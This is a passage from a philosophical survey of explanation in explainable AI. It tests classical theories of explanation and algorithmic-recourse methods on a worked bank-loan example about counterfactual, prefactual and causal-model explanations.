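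Salmon thinks the paresis case is a strong objection to the thesis only if the thesis includes statistical explanations. If an event follows deductively from the premises, it can be deduced before or after it happens. The bank's formula involves no chance, and an income of 4 and a debt of 3 always lead to refusal, so its decisions can be explained before they are made. Repayment is less certain. Suppose that a quarter of borrowers who lose their jobs default. When one of them does, the bank can cite the lost job as the explanation, although it should have predicted beforehand that he would repay. Some explanations of defaults can therefore be given only after the default.

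Knowing the outcome also changes how people may argue from statistics. Someone making a forecast should use all the available evidence. In Hempel's example, John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin, which usually works. If his strain resists penicillin, a quick recovery is improbable, and a forecaster who knew about the strain would have to say so. But someone explaining the recovery already knows that it happened, so if she used all her evidence, her argument would contain its own conclusion. Hempel therefore had to replace the demand for total evidence with a weaker one for explanations, so here explaining and predicting differ in more than timing.

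Once the symmetry thesis had lost its appeal, philosophers largely stopped discussing prediction alongside explanation. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, regrets this. She suggests that we think of explanation as a tool for generating new predictions, though she does not want to revive the thesis. On this view, our applicant has a useful explanation of the bank's refusal if it helps her work out what the bank will do with her next application. The prefactual would then be something she gains from an explanation, which is a weaker claim than that the prefactual is itself an explanation.

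### Causes, and events that have none

Scriven objected to more than the deductive model's treatment of prediction. Suppose someone explains a car's burst radiator by saying that the owner left the car out overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10 °F. For Hempel, this explanation leaves out a law about freezing water. Scriven thought the explanation was complete and that the law only served to justify it if somebody asked. In a 1978 address, Salmon accordingly contrasted two basic conceptions of explanation, an inferential one like Hempel's and a causal one like Scriven's.

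In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis develops the causal conception into the general thesis that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Every event we might want to explain has a long and complicated causal history, and he argues that particular events have no other kind of explanation. The bank's account of the refusal clearly counts as an explanation on this view, because the applicant's debt and income and the bank's choice of formula are all part of the refusal's causal history.

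Suppose that our applicant will return next March with an income of 45,000 euros and that the bank will approve her. The causal history of that approval includes the bank's adoption of its formula, which has already happened, and her pay rise, which has not. In October, the bank can already give her true information about part of this history, and under Lewis's thesis, that information counts as explanatory however early the bank gives it. But if she never applies again, there will be no approval to explain. Whether the bank explained anything in October would then depend on what she did in March.

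This sounds odd, but Hempel and Oppenheim accept something similar. They argue that when later evidence refutes an account that scientists believed on good evidence, we should say it was never a correct explanation, not that it stopped being one. If later discoveries can show that an account never explained anything, perhaps later events can too. The comparison is not exact, because the discoveries concern facts that already held when the account was given, while the events had yet to happen.

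Lewis's account is harder to apply to an event that never happened. The bank never refused the neighbour, so that refusal has no causal history, and the bank can only tell him what the history would have been. The approval that our applicant would have received in March with a higher income has no history either. However, the counterfactual about March does not need to explain that approval. It gives information about the history of her refusal, which did happen, because it implies that her income was one of the causes. Of the two statements, then, only the one about the applicant explains anything on this view.

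### Potential and how-possibly explanations

Hempel and Oppenheim call premises that would explain an event if they were true a "potential explanans". Formally, these premises are a general statement T and a particular statement C, from which E, the statement describing the event, must be deducible. If T is a true theory and C is also true, the premises are an explanans, and E is "explainable" by T. Since true premises have only true consequences, an event is explainable in this sense only if it occurs at some time. But the definition doesn't specify when, so E could describe an event next March, provided that the event does occur.

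Hempel and Oppenheim also require that someone could have given the explanation before the event. For example, we could try to explain the snow on Mount Everest's summit with the law that all metals conduct heat well and an invented premise: "If it is true that the Eiffel Tower, if metal, conducts heat well, then Everest has snow on its summit." The premise is true because Everest does have snow on its summit, and together with the law it entails that the snow is there. Hempel and Oppenheim reject such arguments because, if the law is true, nobody can check the invented premise without first checking whether Everest has snow on its summit, so the premise would have been useless for predicting the snow. A bank would be giving the same kind of explanation if it told our applicant that it refused her for being an unacceptable customer, when the only way to find out who is acceptable is to see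 whom the bank refuses.

A potential explanation can be given before the event. Somebody can assemble the whole argument, check its logic and even confirm the general part, but the particular conditions are not true. For our applicant's next attempt, they may become true when she applies. For the neighbour, the statement that he applies with an income of 5 and a debt of 5 is false and stays false, so the bank's explanation of his refusal will always be only potential.

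A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, usually to a person who did not see how it could, without claiming that it did or had to. Salmon discusses an example of Bromberger's from 1962: "Someone explained to somebody how World War II might have been avoided." The war was not avoided, but the sentence is still good English, and Bromberger took such sentences as his main subject. He concluded that somebody who explains something knows the right answer to a question and supplies the facts and instruction that a puzzled listener needs. Typically, the listener already has decisive reason to reject every answer she can think of. The question must have a right answer, but it need not be about an event that occurred.

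Bromberger's account also excludes some questions. We can tell somebody whether it will rain tomorrow, but we cannot explain to her whether it will, because she can already think of both answers and only needs to hear which is right. "Will the bank approve me next year?" is the same sort of question, and the reply is a forecast. "How could anyone with my debt get a loan?" may leave our applicant with no idea of an answer, and the bank can explain that to her before she applies. In a later paper (1966), Bromberger was stricter about "why" questions, whose answers must belong to a deductive explanation of a fact. The neighbour can ask only how the bank would have treated him.

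This result suits the counterfactual about March very well. The counterfactual explains one way our applicant could have received the loan and does not exclude others. Having 10,000 euros less debt would have been just as good an answer. But a how-possibly explanation of an approval that never happened does not yet explain why she was refused. For that, she also has to see that her actual figures fell short.

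### What would happen under changed conditions

James Woodward's 2003 account comes closest to making hypothetical cases part of every explanation. It relies on the idea of an intervention, a change to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first. This solves the flagpole problem, because cutting the pole in half shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. It also solves another well-known counterexample to the deductive model, in which John Jones's failure to get pregnant is explained by his regularly taking his wife's contraceptive pills. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but he still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

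White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, quote Woodward's definition in full. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, we need a generalisation G that relates changes in some variable X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Three conditions apply:

1. These statements, and the statement that Y has the value y, are true or approximately true.
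2. According to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some intervention would change X to a different value x′, and G correctly describes the different value y′ that Y would then take.

For our applicant, G is the bank's formula, x is an income of 4 and a debt of 3, and y is a refusal. The formula returns a refusal for these figures, as the second condition requires. An income of 4.5 with the same debt is a suitable x′, because the bank would then approve. The third condition is about a case that has not occurred, and Woodward requires only that the intervention be possible. An explanation that is true only of what happened would fail his test.

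But the definition's first condition requires the thing we are explaining to be true, so it excludes some statements about what has not happened. Under this condition, we can use hypothetical cases only to explain something true, which is stricter than the usual summary of Woodward's view, that explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The approval next year and the neighbour's refusal fail the first condition, at least for now.

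The bank could avoid this problem by running its software on the neighbour's figures. That would produce an actual output, a refusal, which the formula would explain by Woodward's definition. If nobody runs the software, there is only the arithmetical fact that 2 × 5 − 5 = 5, and it is doubtful whether arithmetic causes anything. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, notes that statements about what would have been the case can be true without being causal. If the molecules of a diamond were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had other factors, but this does not involve causation. The statement about the neighbour may be closer to these examples than to an account of a decision. A defender could answer that it concerns what the bank's computer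 would have done, and a computer's operations have causes and effects.

### How much a counterfactual explains

Several writers have applied Woodward's account to XAI. As Baron reports, Stefan Buijsman argued in 2022 that it should replace the usual counterfactual approach, because a real explanation needs a generalisation that connects causes to effects. White and d'Avila Garcez reach the same conclusion using the example of Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and whose bank has refused him a loan. The bank tells him that it would have accepted him if he earned $35,000. This could be true of a system that ignores salary below $35,000, or of one that would also have accepted $34,000 if he enrolled on an MBA. Mr Jones cannot tell which system he is dealing with. He has learned nothing about how much each input matters, what form its influence takes or how the inputs interact.

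White and d'Avila Garcez also criticise where the idea came from. Wachter and colleagues cited the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition for knowledge: if p were not true, the person would not believe p. White and d'Avila Garcez object that Wachter and colleagues gave no argument for turning a condition on knowledge into a form of explanation. They add that nobody in physics would accept a list of counterfactual cases in place of the governing equation.

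White and d'Avila Garcez's remedy is a method of their own that fits an equation to a model's behaviour around one case and reports it with counterfactuals and a measure of error. In their example, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. If the person were married, the network would give 0.57, while the fitted equation estimates 0.61, so the reported error is 0.04. The equations can become too complicated for ordinary users, and White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a bank customer may want to know only which inputs mattered most.

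Their paper's title says that counterfactuals explain "little", not "nothing", because they accept that a counterfactual identifies some of the causes of a decision. They call the result a shallow causal explanation at best. Their criticism applies to future decisions as well as past ones. If our applicant hears only that 45,000 euros will be enough next year, she is as badly informed as Mr Jones, but the formula would inform her well about both years. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports a harsher judgment by Juan Durán, who claims that current XAI models do not qualify as genuine explanations at all. His claim would also cover both past and future decisions.

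In a 2022 review, Chou and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether counterfactual methods identify the causes of a model's output, since nobody had checked the results against a proper account of causation. Baron checks them using Woodward's definition, under which an input is a cause of the output if some intervention on it would change the output while everything else stays fixed. He distinguishes two guarantees a method might offer, that it always gives some genuine causal information and that it always gives all of it.

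Counterfactual methods pass the first test. If changing one input reverses the decision, that input is a cause by definition. If the decision changes only when twenty inputs change together, we can treat the twenty as a single variable that is a cause, and each input is part of that cause. Baron therefore resolves Chou and colleagues' doubt in favour of the methods.

Counterfactual methods fail the second test because most report only the smallest changes that would reverse a decision, so they may omit an input that reverses it at a more extreme value. Baron imagines a man called Alex who suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. A dishonest bank could measure distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income, savings or debt. Every counterfactual Alex received would be true and would name a real cause, but none would mention race. He needs the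 complete list to know whether he has grounds to contest the decision. An applicant who is planning ahead also needs it, because advice based on an incomplete list can lead her to seek a pay rise when the real obstacle is her race.

### Explanation or recommendation?

In *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022), Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien propose treating algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how a person can get a better decision from a model later, as a recommendation problem rather than an explanation problem. If they are right, much of what XAI researchers say about future decisions is recommendation rather than bad explanation, and has its own standards.

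The loan example supports them in two ways. An explanation of the refusal has to be true of the decision in March, whereas a recommendation has to be good for the applicant. If her age had been one of the causes, the bank would have had to mention it in a full explanation, but a sensible adviser would leave it out because she can't change it. Baron draws a related distinction between understanding what caused an output and understanding what a person can change. Advice can also be good without explaining anything. A clerk who has noticed that applications with a guarantor usually succeed can tell her to find one, even if neither of them knows why it works.

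Other researchers keep explanation and recommendation together. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) say that recourse is concerned with giving people both explanations and recommendations, though their subtitle lists "contrastive explanations" and "consequential recommendations" separately. Wachter and colleagues made future success one of the three aims of explanation. Under Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's proposal, that aim would need its own standards.

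The best reply is an inference from Woodward's definition, which he did not write with recourse in mind. "The bank will approve you if you earn 45,000 euros and still owe 30,000" is a claim about what the decision depends on, and it can be true even if she could never earn that much. "Ask your employer for a rise" is advice, which we should judge by whether she can follow it and whether it is worth the trouble. The claim about the bank also follows from the same formula that explains her refusal in March, so a bank that has properly explained the refusal has already given her the means to work it out. Likewise, a doctor who explains how salt raises blood pressure has given an explanation, whether or not he also recommends eating less of it.

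This reply defends only part of what people call recourse. It works if the bank supplies the formula, or at least a reliable piece of it. If an unreadable network has only approved some trial figures, the applicant has a fact about the network and a reason to act, but hardly any generalisation. The reply shows that a statement about next year can be part of an explanation of how the bank's decisions already depend on income and debt. It does not show that the bank has explained next year's approval. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien can accept all of this and still insist that choosing the best advice is a different task.

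### The four statements again

We can now put the bank's four statements to the three main theories.

| Statement | Hempel and Oppenheim | Lewis | Woodward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the bank refused the applicant | Explanation, if the rule may stand in for a law | Explanation | Explanation, provided that it includes the formula |
| With 45,000 euros, she would have received the loan | Not an explanation by itself | Explains the refusal by pointing to a cause | Incomplete without the formula |
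| With 45,000 euros, she will receive it next time | Prediction of the same logical form, if she applies | Information about an approval that may never occur | Follows from the formula, but there is no approval to explain yet |
| The bank would have refused the neighbour | Potential explanation only | No event, so nothing to explain | Explanation only of a trial run |

The theories differ most over the counterfactual about March, which XAI researchers most readily call an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim would reject it even though the refusal took place, because it states no general rule and the refusal does not follow from it. Lewis would accept it, because he requires only some information about the causes. For Woodward, it is part of an explanation, and the formula would complete it.

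Hempel and Oppenheim, Lewis, and Woodward all require the explained event to take place at some time, but none of them rejects the prefactual simply because it comes before the event. For Hempel and Oppenheim and for Lewis, its status as an explanation depends on whether she applies and the bank approves her. The neighbour's refusal never takes place, so his is the only case to which all three permanently deny the word "explanation", unless the bank runs a trial.

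One might defend his case by saying that the bank is explaining its rule to him, not a decision. But explaining a rule can mean two things. Hempel and Oppenheim explain a general regularity by deriving it from a wider one, as physicists derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws. To explain its rule in this sense, the bank would have to say why it doubles income and sets the threshold at 6, perhaps by citing its records of who repaid. None of the four statements does that. In the everyday sense, explaining a rule means showing somebody how it works. The neighbour is an excellent example for this, because he earns more than our applicant and the bank would still have refused him over his debt.

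## Causal models of outcomes that have not occurred

A bank that knows its own rule can work out how it would have treated the neighbour, although he never applied. Computer scientists have developed ways to do this for models far more complicated than the loan formula. These methods help to show what would make the results true, but they don't settle whether the results count as explanations. Knowing what would make a result true matters most for promises about next year's loan, which depend on the applicant's finances and the bank's future conduct as well as on today's software.

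### Searching for the nearest approval

Anyone can find the applicant's missing 5,000 euros by rearranging the readable formula. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so Wachter and colleagues adapt the procedure that trains such networks. During training, a computer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control its behaviour, until the outputs are close to the known answers. During the search for a counterfactual, the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the applicant's figures instead. It looks for the altered figures x′ that solve

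min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the applicant's actual figures, x′ is the altered figures, f(x′) is the network's score on the altered figures, and y′ is the score she wants. The first term is large when the altered figures miss that score, and d measures how far they are from her actual figures. The number λ sets how much weight a miss gets. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to y′. The search may settle on an x′ that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

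For d, they suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. This tends to favour answers that change only a few inputs. Suppose that incomes and debts both have a spread of 1 among the bank's customers. Raising our applicant's income by 0.5 then counts as a distance of 0.5 and cutting her debt by 1 counts as 1, so the search returns the higher income. If debts have a spread of 4, the cut in debt counts as only 0.25, and the search returns that instead. The counterfactual she hears can therefore depend on how much other people's debts vary.

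Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small network with 941 weights. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be average. A distance that did not adjust for the spread of each variable gave absurd answers. One student's race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, became 0.3. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, two students with grade averages of 3.7 and 2.7 received counterfactual averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The adjusted distance gave readable answers. One student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. Both black students would have needed a higher exam score and to be white.

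That last answer is true of the network and is valuable evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. But it does not establish what grades a student would have received if she had grown up white, since her schooling and exam score might also have been different. The search changes the entry for race and leaves the rest of the record unchanged, unless changing something else brings the predicted score closer to the target.

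Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent of one another. They argue that this is sensible when people use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, because a clerk who mistypes a debt does not also change the income. They add that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public, though they accept that experts may need them, for example to decide which treatment would move a patient out of a risk group. Their first argument holds for contesting a decision but not for getting a better one later, because our applicant, like a doctor choosing a treatment, then has to decide what to change in the world.

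Even for claims about the software, it isn't enough for the altered input to be close to the original. Wachter and colleagues note that researchers use essentially the same search to fool image classifiers, and that it finds changes people can barely see but that completely alter the label. The altered pictures seem to lie just outside the range of real images. Karimi and colleagues therefore include plausibility in their definition. If h is the model's decision and P is the set of plausible inputs, the contrastive explanations of a decision on x are all the x′ in P for which h(x′) ≠ h(x). An applicant with a negative debt would easily satisfy the inequality, but she would be no use as an example.

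### Interventions and counterfactuals

We need a model of both the world and the software to predict the effects of a change in the world. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) uses structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has exogenous variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. It also has an equation for each endogenous variable, stating how its causes produce it, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

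Suppose that the bank's customers use part of any extra income to pay off debt, so that each extra unit of income lowers debt by half a unit. A structural causal model of the loan is then:

- income = u₁
- debt = u₂ − 0.5 × income
- score = 2 × income − debt
- decision = approve if score ≥ 6, and otherwise refuse

u₁ is whatever determines a customer's income, and u₂ is everything besides income that affects her debt, such as rent. The last two lines are the bank's rule. The second line is a claim about the customers, and whether it is true does not depend on the bank.

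An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Pearl writes do(income = 4.4) for setting income to 4.4, regardless of the value u₁ would have given it. This differs from observing that somebody earns 4.4. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives an example in which people with savings of over a million rent a safety deposit box, and savings count towards a loan. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a program could learn to predict approvals from boxes. But it would be absurd to advise a refused applicant to rent one, because renting a box would not increase their savings.

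An interventional question asks what will happen if somebody makes a change. Suppose the bank knows only that u₂ is 5 for half of its customers and 6 for the other half. If it could set a random customer's income to 4.4, her debt would be 2.8 or 3.8 and her score 6 or 5, so she would have an even chance of a loan. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to a particular person, given what did happen. The calculation has three steps, and for our applicant they are:

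1. Abduction: work out the exogenous variables from the facts. She earned 4 and owed 3, so u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.
2. Action: replace the income equation with income = 4.4.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything else. Her debt is 5 − 2.2 = 2.8, her score is 8.8 − 2.8 = 6, and the bank approves.

So an income of 44,000 euros would have been enough in March. Changing only her income in the bank's formula puts the requirement at 45,000, because that calculation keeps her debt at 30,000 even though part of the extra money would have reduced it.

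Interventions and counterfactuals differ in how much we know about the individual, not in whether the outcome is in the future or the past. Beckers points out that predicting the result of an action belongs with counterfactuals when the action takes place against the background of an existing observation. Our applicant is in this position when she plans her next application. The bank already knows that her u₂ is 5, so the same three steps that gave 44,000 euros for last March give 44,000 for next March.

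Applying the answer to next March requires a further assumption. Karimi and colleagues note that such advice commonly assumes a stationary world, where actions that would have worked in the past will work now. For our applicant, this means assuming that her rent and other circumstances leave u₂ at 5, that extra income still reduces her debt at the same rate, and that the bank does not change its rule.

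The neighbour's counterfactual can be computed without a loan decision, because abduction uses only his income and debt, which are facts whether or not he ever applies. He earns 5 and owes 5, so his u₂ is 7.5. To get a loan, he would have needed an income of 5.4, which would have lowered his debt to 4.8 and given him a score of 10.8 − 4.8 = 6.

### Profiles and actions

Karimi and colleagues use this framework to separate two questions that a refused loan applicant usually has, which are what profile would have led to a loan and what actions would have led her to develop that profile. A contrastive explanation answers the first by changing the inputs to the software, where changing one input doesn't affect the others. A "consequential recommendation" answers the second by intervening in a causal model of the world and then feeding the results into the software. Karimi and colleagues call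 both counterfactual.

In the loan example, the nearest profile differs from the one that the best action produces. If incomes and debts have the same spread, the profile with an income of 4.5 and a debt of 3 is 0.5 from the applicant. A pay rise of 0.4 gives her an income of 4.4 and a debt of 2.8, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 away. A search for the nearest profile therefore selects the one that requires the larger pay rise.

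The formula can also understate the income she needs. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and her debt rises by 50 cents for each extra euro she earns. If she follows the formula and earns 45,000 euros, her debt rises to 32,500 euros and her score is 9 − 3.25 = 5.75. The bank refuses her again, although the statement about the formula was correct.

According to Karimi and colleagues, every consequential recommendation implies a contrastive explanation, but not the reverse. Recommending a pay rise also identifies a profile that the software would approve, but describing such a profile does not show the applicant how to reach it. They connect this with Lewis's idea of causal history. Explaining the refusal only requires going back to the inputs, while giving advice requires going back to the causes of those inputs. Such advice therefore requires more causal knowledge than explaining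 the refusal does, whether or not it counts as an explanation. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than 50 technical papers in 2020 and found that the vast majority produced only contrastive explanations.

Beckers draws a similar line between explanations of a model, which help people to trust or audit it, and "action-guiding" explanations, which have to take account of the world. In his own loan example, the bank approves if income + 5 × savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal the customer's initial deposit plus three tenths of her income. An applicant with an income of 75,000, savings of 25,000 and therefore a deposit of 2,500 falls short by 25,000. If her savings stay fixed, she needs an income of 100,000. If her savings grow with her income, she needs only 85,000, since her savings would then be 28,000. (Strictly, both figures land exactly on the threshold, so she would need slightly more.)

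Beckers wants an explanation to state which variables it holds fixed and which ones nobody may interfere with, because the causal answer alone could mislead an applicant. If she hears "85,000", she may think that her savings no longer matter and spend some of them. Our applicant could make the same mistake. If she earns 44,000 euros but spends the whole pay rise, her debt stays at 30,000 and her score is only 5.8. Her explanation might be: "You would have received the loan with 44,000 euros instead of 40,000, provided that your debt had kept responding to your income as it does now."

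His formal definition of a "sufficient explanation" does not require the outcome to have occurred, although he writes that we predict an event before it takes place and explain it afterwards. A sufficient explanation consists of values that guarantee an outcome and a list of variables that must be free from interference. For example, savings of 45,001 are a sufficient explanation of loan approval, because five times that amount exceeds 225,000 whatever the applicant earns. This is true even if nobody has such savings or has received a loan, since only an "actual" sufficient explanation requires the values to hold in fact.

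Beckers then builds a counterfactual explanation from an actual sufficient explanation of one outcome and a sufficient explanation of another. An income of 75,000 with a deposit of 2,500 is an actual sufficient explanation of the refusal, while an income just over 85,000 with the same deposit is a sufficient explanation of an approval. By these definitions, anyone who gives a counterfactual explanation of a refusal also gives a sufficient explanation of an approval that never happened. Beckers does not draw this inference himself, and he would presumably reply that only the refusal is an explained event. But his informal remark relies on a difference in tense that his formal theory does not use.

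Explanations of successes can guide future action too. Beckers imagines a loan applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, whose income alone was enough to get the loan. With an income of 200,000, she would still have received it thanks to her savings, but that income would not have guaranteed it by itself. Beckers therefore counts her earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 as an actual cause of the approval. This is useful to know if she is thinking of changing jobs and spending her savings before she applies again.

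Beckers proves that these distinctions disappear when no input to the model causes any other. In that case, Wachter and colleagues' independence assumption is harmless, and changing one entry in the record has the same effect as making that change in the world. He thinks such cases are rare. His analysis assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, so it defines good advice but does not offer a practical way to find it.

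### Explaining an action by its effects

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) gives a definition of explanation that refers explicitly to the future. It extends a program that answers why-questions by following the arrows of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If someone asks why an imaginary patient called Hans has poor mobility, the program answers that his health is poor, mostly because of his age, although his nutrition is good. The extended version builds a tree with the variable in question at its root. For a "retrospective" explanation, it adds the variable's causes, then their causes, and so on up to a chosen depth. For an "anticipative" explanation, it adds effects instead. It can leave out weak influences in both kinds of explanation.

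Dhami and Kersting apply anticipative explanation to a simple computer game in which a character called Mario can collect coins, pick up a power-up, collide with an enemy or run to the goal. When Mario runs towards the enemy, the explanation lists which outcomes this makes more likely in the next time step, such as a collision, and which it makes less likely, such as a higher score. They state that such an explanation can be given while the future is still uncertain.

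The event in question is nevertheless a present one. A why-question counts as valid only if the variable really is above or below some comparison value at the time, so somebody can ask why Mario is targeting the enemy only while he is doing so. What has not happened yet is the collision, which forms part of the answer. Similarly, we might explain why our applicant is asking for a pay rise by saying that it would get her a loan. This is an ordinary explanation of her request, and it remains a good one if the bank later refuses her. It does not explain an approval before the approval occurs. (One of the paper's definitions reverses the roles and treats the present action as explaining its effects. That would be closer to explaining the future, but the examples do not develop it.)

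An effect explains an action in this way only if the agent was aiming for it. The causal graph has no information about aims, so the list for Mario mixes a plausible goal, the collision, with a lower score, which few players would want. The program also reports that targeting the enemy has a positive effect on the enemy's existence, which looks more like a pattern in the recorded games than cause and effect. Dhami and Kersting learned the graphs statistically from 500 recorded games and treated them as causal for the demonstration. Their other tests used synthetic data, so the work shows that a program can produce anticipative explanations but gives little evidence about how good they are.

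### Systems that can always explain

Other formal work still requires the event to have happened. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, define a why-query so that the outcome must be part of the observed evidence. Their framework therefore cannot explain our applicant's next approval or the neighbour's refusal. It uses unrealised cases only for comparison. To measure how much certain inputs contributed to an outcome, the method compares that outcome with what would have happened if those inputs had taken values typical of the population. The bank might explain the refusal by comparing our applicant's debt of 30,000 euros with its customers' usual debts.

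In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber study explainability rather than individual explanations, and define it as a property of a whole system over all its possible runs. One version of their requirement is that whenever an applicant does not receive a job offer, she knows of some attributes with which she would have received one. She knows a statement if it is true in every run that fits what she has observed so far.

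Their example is a company that hires in rounds. In each round, the recruiter chooses a preferred field and gender, the applicant independently chooses the attributes she applies with, and she gets an offer if they match. In one version of the system, she can see the recruiter's preference after the decision, while in the other she never sees it. Suppose a woman applies with a background in IT when the recruiter wanted a woman from sales. In the first version, she learns that a background in sales would have got her the offer, so the requirement holds. In the second, she knows only that something should have been different.

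Neither version helps her get the next offer, because the recruiter can choose a new preference in every round. A system can therefore be fully explainable in this sense without giving anyone recourse. Each explanation concerns a refusal that has already happened, but the requirement covers every possible run of the system, including those that never take place, and engineers can check it before anybody applies. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a system with a finite number of states meets the requirement. If explainability is a capacity, as the word suggests, it seems right to define it over all possible runs, so that a bank's system is explainable partly because of what the bank could have told the neighbour.

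### Advice that stops being true

The bank could make any of these three statements to the applicant, and each requires more to be true than the one before.

| Statement | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The formula approves an income of 45,000 euros with a debt of 30,000 | The bank has described its formula correctly |
| With an income of 44,000 euros, you would have received the loan in March | The formula is correct, and her debt would have fallen as the causal model predicts |
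| If you raise your income to 44,000 euros, you will receive the loan next March | Her debt falls as predicted, nothing else changes her finances, and the bank keeps its rule |

Suppose the bank raises its threshold from 6 to 6.5 before she returns. With an income of 44,000 euros and a debt of 28,000, she scores 6 and the bank refuses her. If she earned 45,000, the income calculated from the formula, her debt would be 27,500 and her score 6.25, which is still too low. She would need to earn 46,000. The first two statements are still true because both concern the formula of last March, and the causal model was also right about her debt.

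A threshold can rise even if nobody decides to raise it. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated people competing for a fixed number of loans or places. Each simulation started with 100 people and ran for 50 rounds. In every round, the ten people with the highest scores succeeded and left, and the lowest successful score became the threshold. The others learned what they would need to reach it, and some of them acted on the advice. Eight to twelve newcomers joined before the next round.

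The researchers defined "recourse reliability" as the share of people who succeeded among those who acted on the advice and reached the previous threshold. For example, suppose ten loans are available, twenty refused applicants raise their scores to exactly last round's threshold, and four newcomers score higher. Six loans are left for the twenty, so reliability is 6 / 20, or 30%. Most of the people who followed the advice are refused again, even though the threshold has not moved.

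The threshold rarely stayed stable in the simulations. People who had done what the advice required still missed out if it rose, and had worked harder than necessary if it fell. Reliability tended to decline even in the simulations where people followed the advice exactly or not at all and the threshold hardly moved. It was close to zero once about half or more of the refused applicants acted on their advice and at least nine newcomers arrived in each round. (The paper calls the setting behind this result both the ease and the difficulty of acting on advice, but in the equations for these simulations, a higher value makes more people act.) Advice thus becomes less reliable when more people can follow it.

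In these simulations, the rule for scoring people never changed, and competition alone made the advice unreliable. Fonseca and colleagues also describe earlier work on models that do change. Ferrario and Loi studied "unfortunate counterfactual events", in which someone receives a recommendation and an update to the model then makes it invalid. Altmeyer and colleagues studied how recourse itself can cause such updates. In their simulations, the model was retrained on data that included people who had followed advice, and the threshold shifted considerably over time. At the bank, if many customers reach a score of exactly 6 and some of them then fail to repay, a retrained model may set a higher threshold for the next applicants.

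The bank could guard against changes to its rule by recommending more than the minimum. If it had told our applicant to aim for 46,000 euros instead of 44,000, its advice would still have worked under the new threshold. But she would have had to find another 2,000 euros, which would have been unnecessary if the bank had kept its rule. Rawal and colleagues, whose work Fonseca and colleagues also report, showed theoretically that a trade-off exists between keeping the recommended change small and keeping the advice valid when the data change.

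Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract to honour the advice, which would protect an applicant if the threshold changed. But a bank that can make only ten loans could not sign such a contract with twenty people. Fonseca and colleagues propose instead that institutions measure how reliable their past advice has been and tell people how uncertain the advice is. Their evidence comes from simulations with invented people, so it shows how advice can fail but not how often real banks' advice does. The problem is plausible, though. In their example of college admissions, an applicant who raises her test score to last year's standard may find that the university has become more selective.

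### Who knows the causal model?

The causal calculation also depended on the assumption that extra income lowers debt by half as much. The bank could not establish this from its records alone. Even if customers with an extra unit of income owe half a unit less, the records would fit two different explanations. People may use higher incomes to pay off their debts, in which case 44,000 euros would have been enough for our applicant. Or cautious people may both earn more and borrow less, while a pay rise in itself leaves debt unchanged, in which case she would have needed 45,000.

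Lee and colleagues describe structural causal models as "almost never identifiable from data". They cite the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that data from one level of the hierarchy (observation, intervention, counterfactual) are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher level. An experiment that gave pay rises to randomly chosen customers would show whether income affects debt on average, but even experimental data may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a trial finds that half the customers who receive budgeting advice pay off their debts within a year, and so do half of those who don't receive it. The advice may have affected nobody, or it may have helped some customers and harmed as many others. The trial therefore can't show whether a particular customer who received the advice and paid off her debts would have done so without it.

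Karimi accepts these difficulties but argues that the causal model is what XAI has been missing. Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of a ground truth, a correct answer to check explanations against. Karimi responds that the true causal model of the system is that ground truth. Two theorems support this. The first is that the true model is sufficient to answer six kinds of question about data, models and decisions, including why a decision would have been different with a different input. The second is that any other model answers at least one of them wrongly.

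The theorems are less informative than they sound. An answer counts as "accurate and complete" only if it matches what the true causal model predicts, so the first theorem follows almost directly from that definition. The second assumes that the six kinds of question can distinguish any two causal models, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and describes the true causal model as an ideal that researchers hardly ever have but can try to approximate, like the theoretically best possible classifier.

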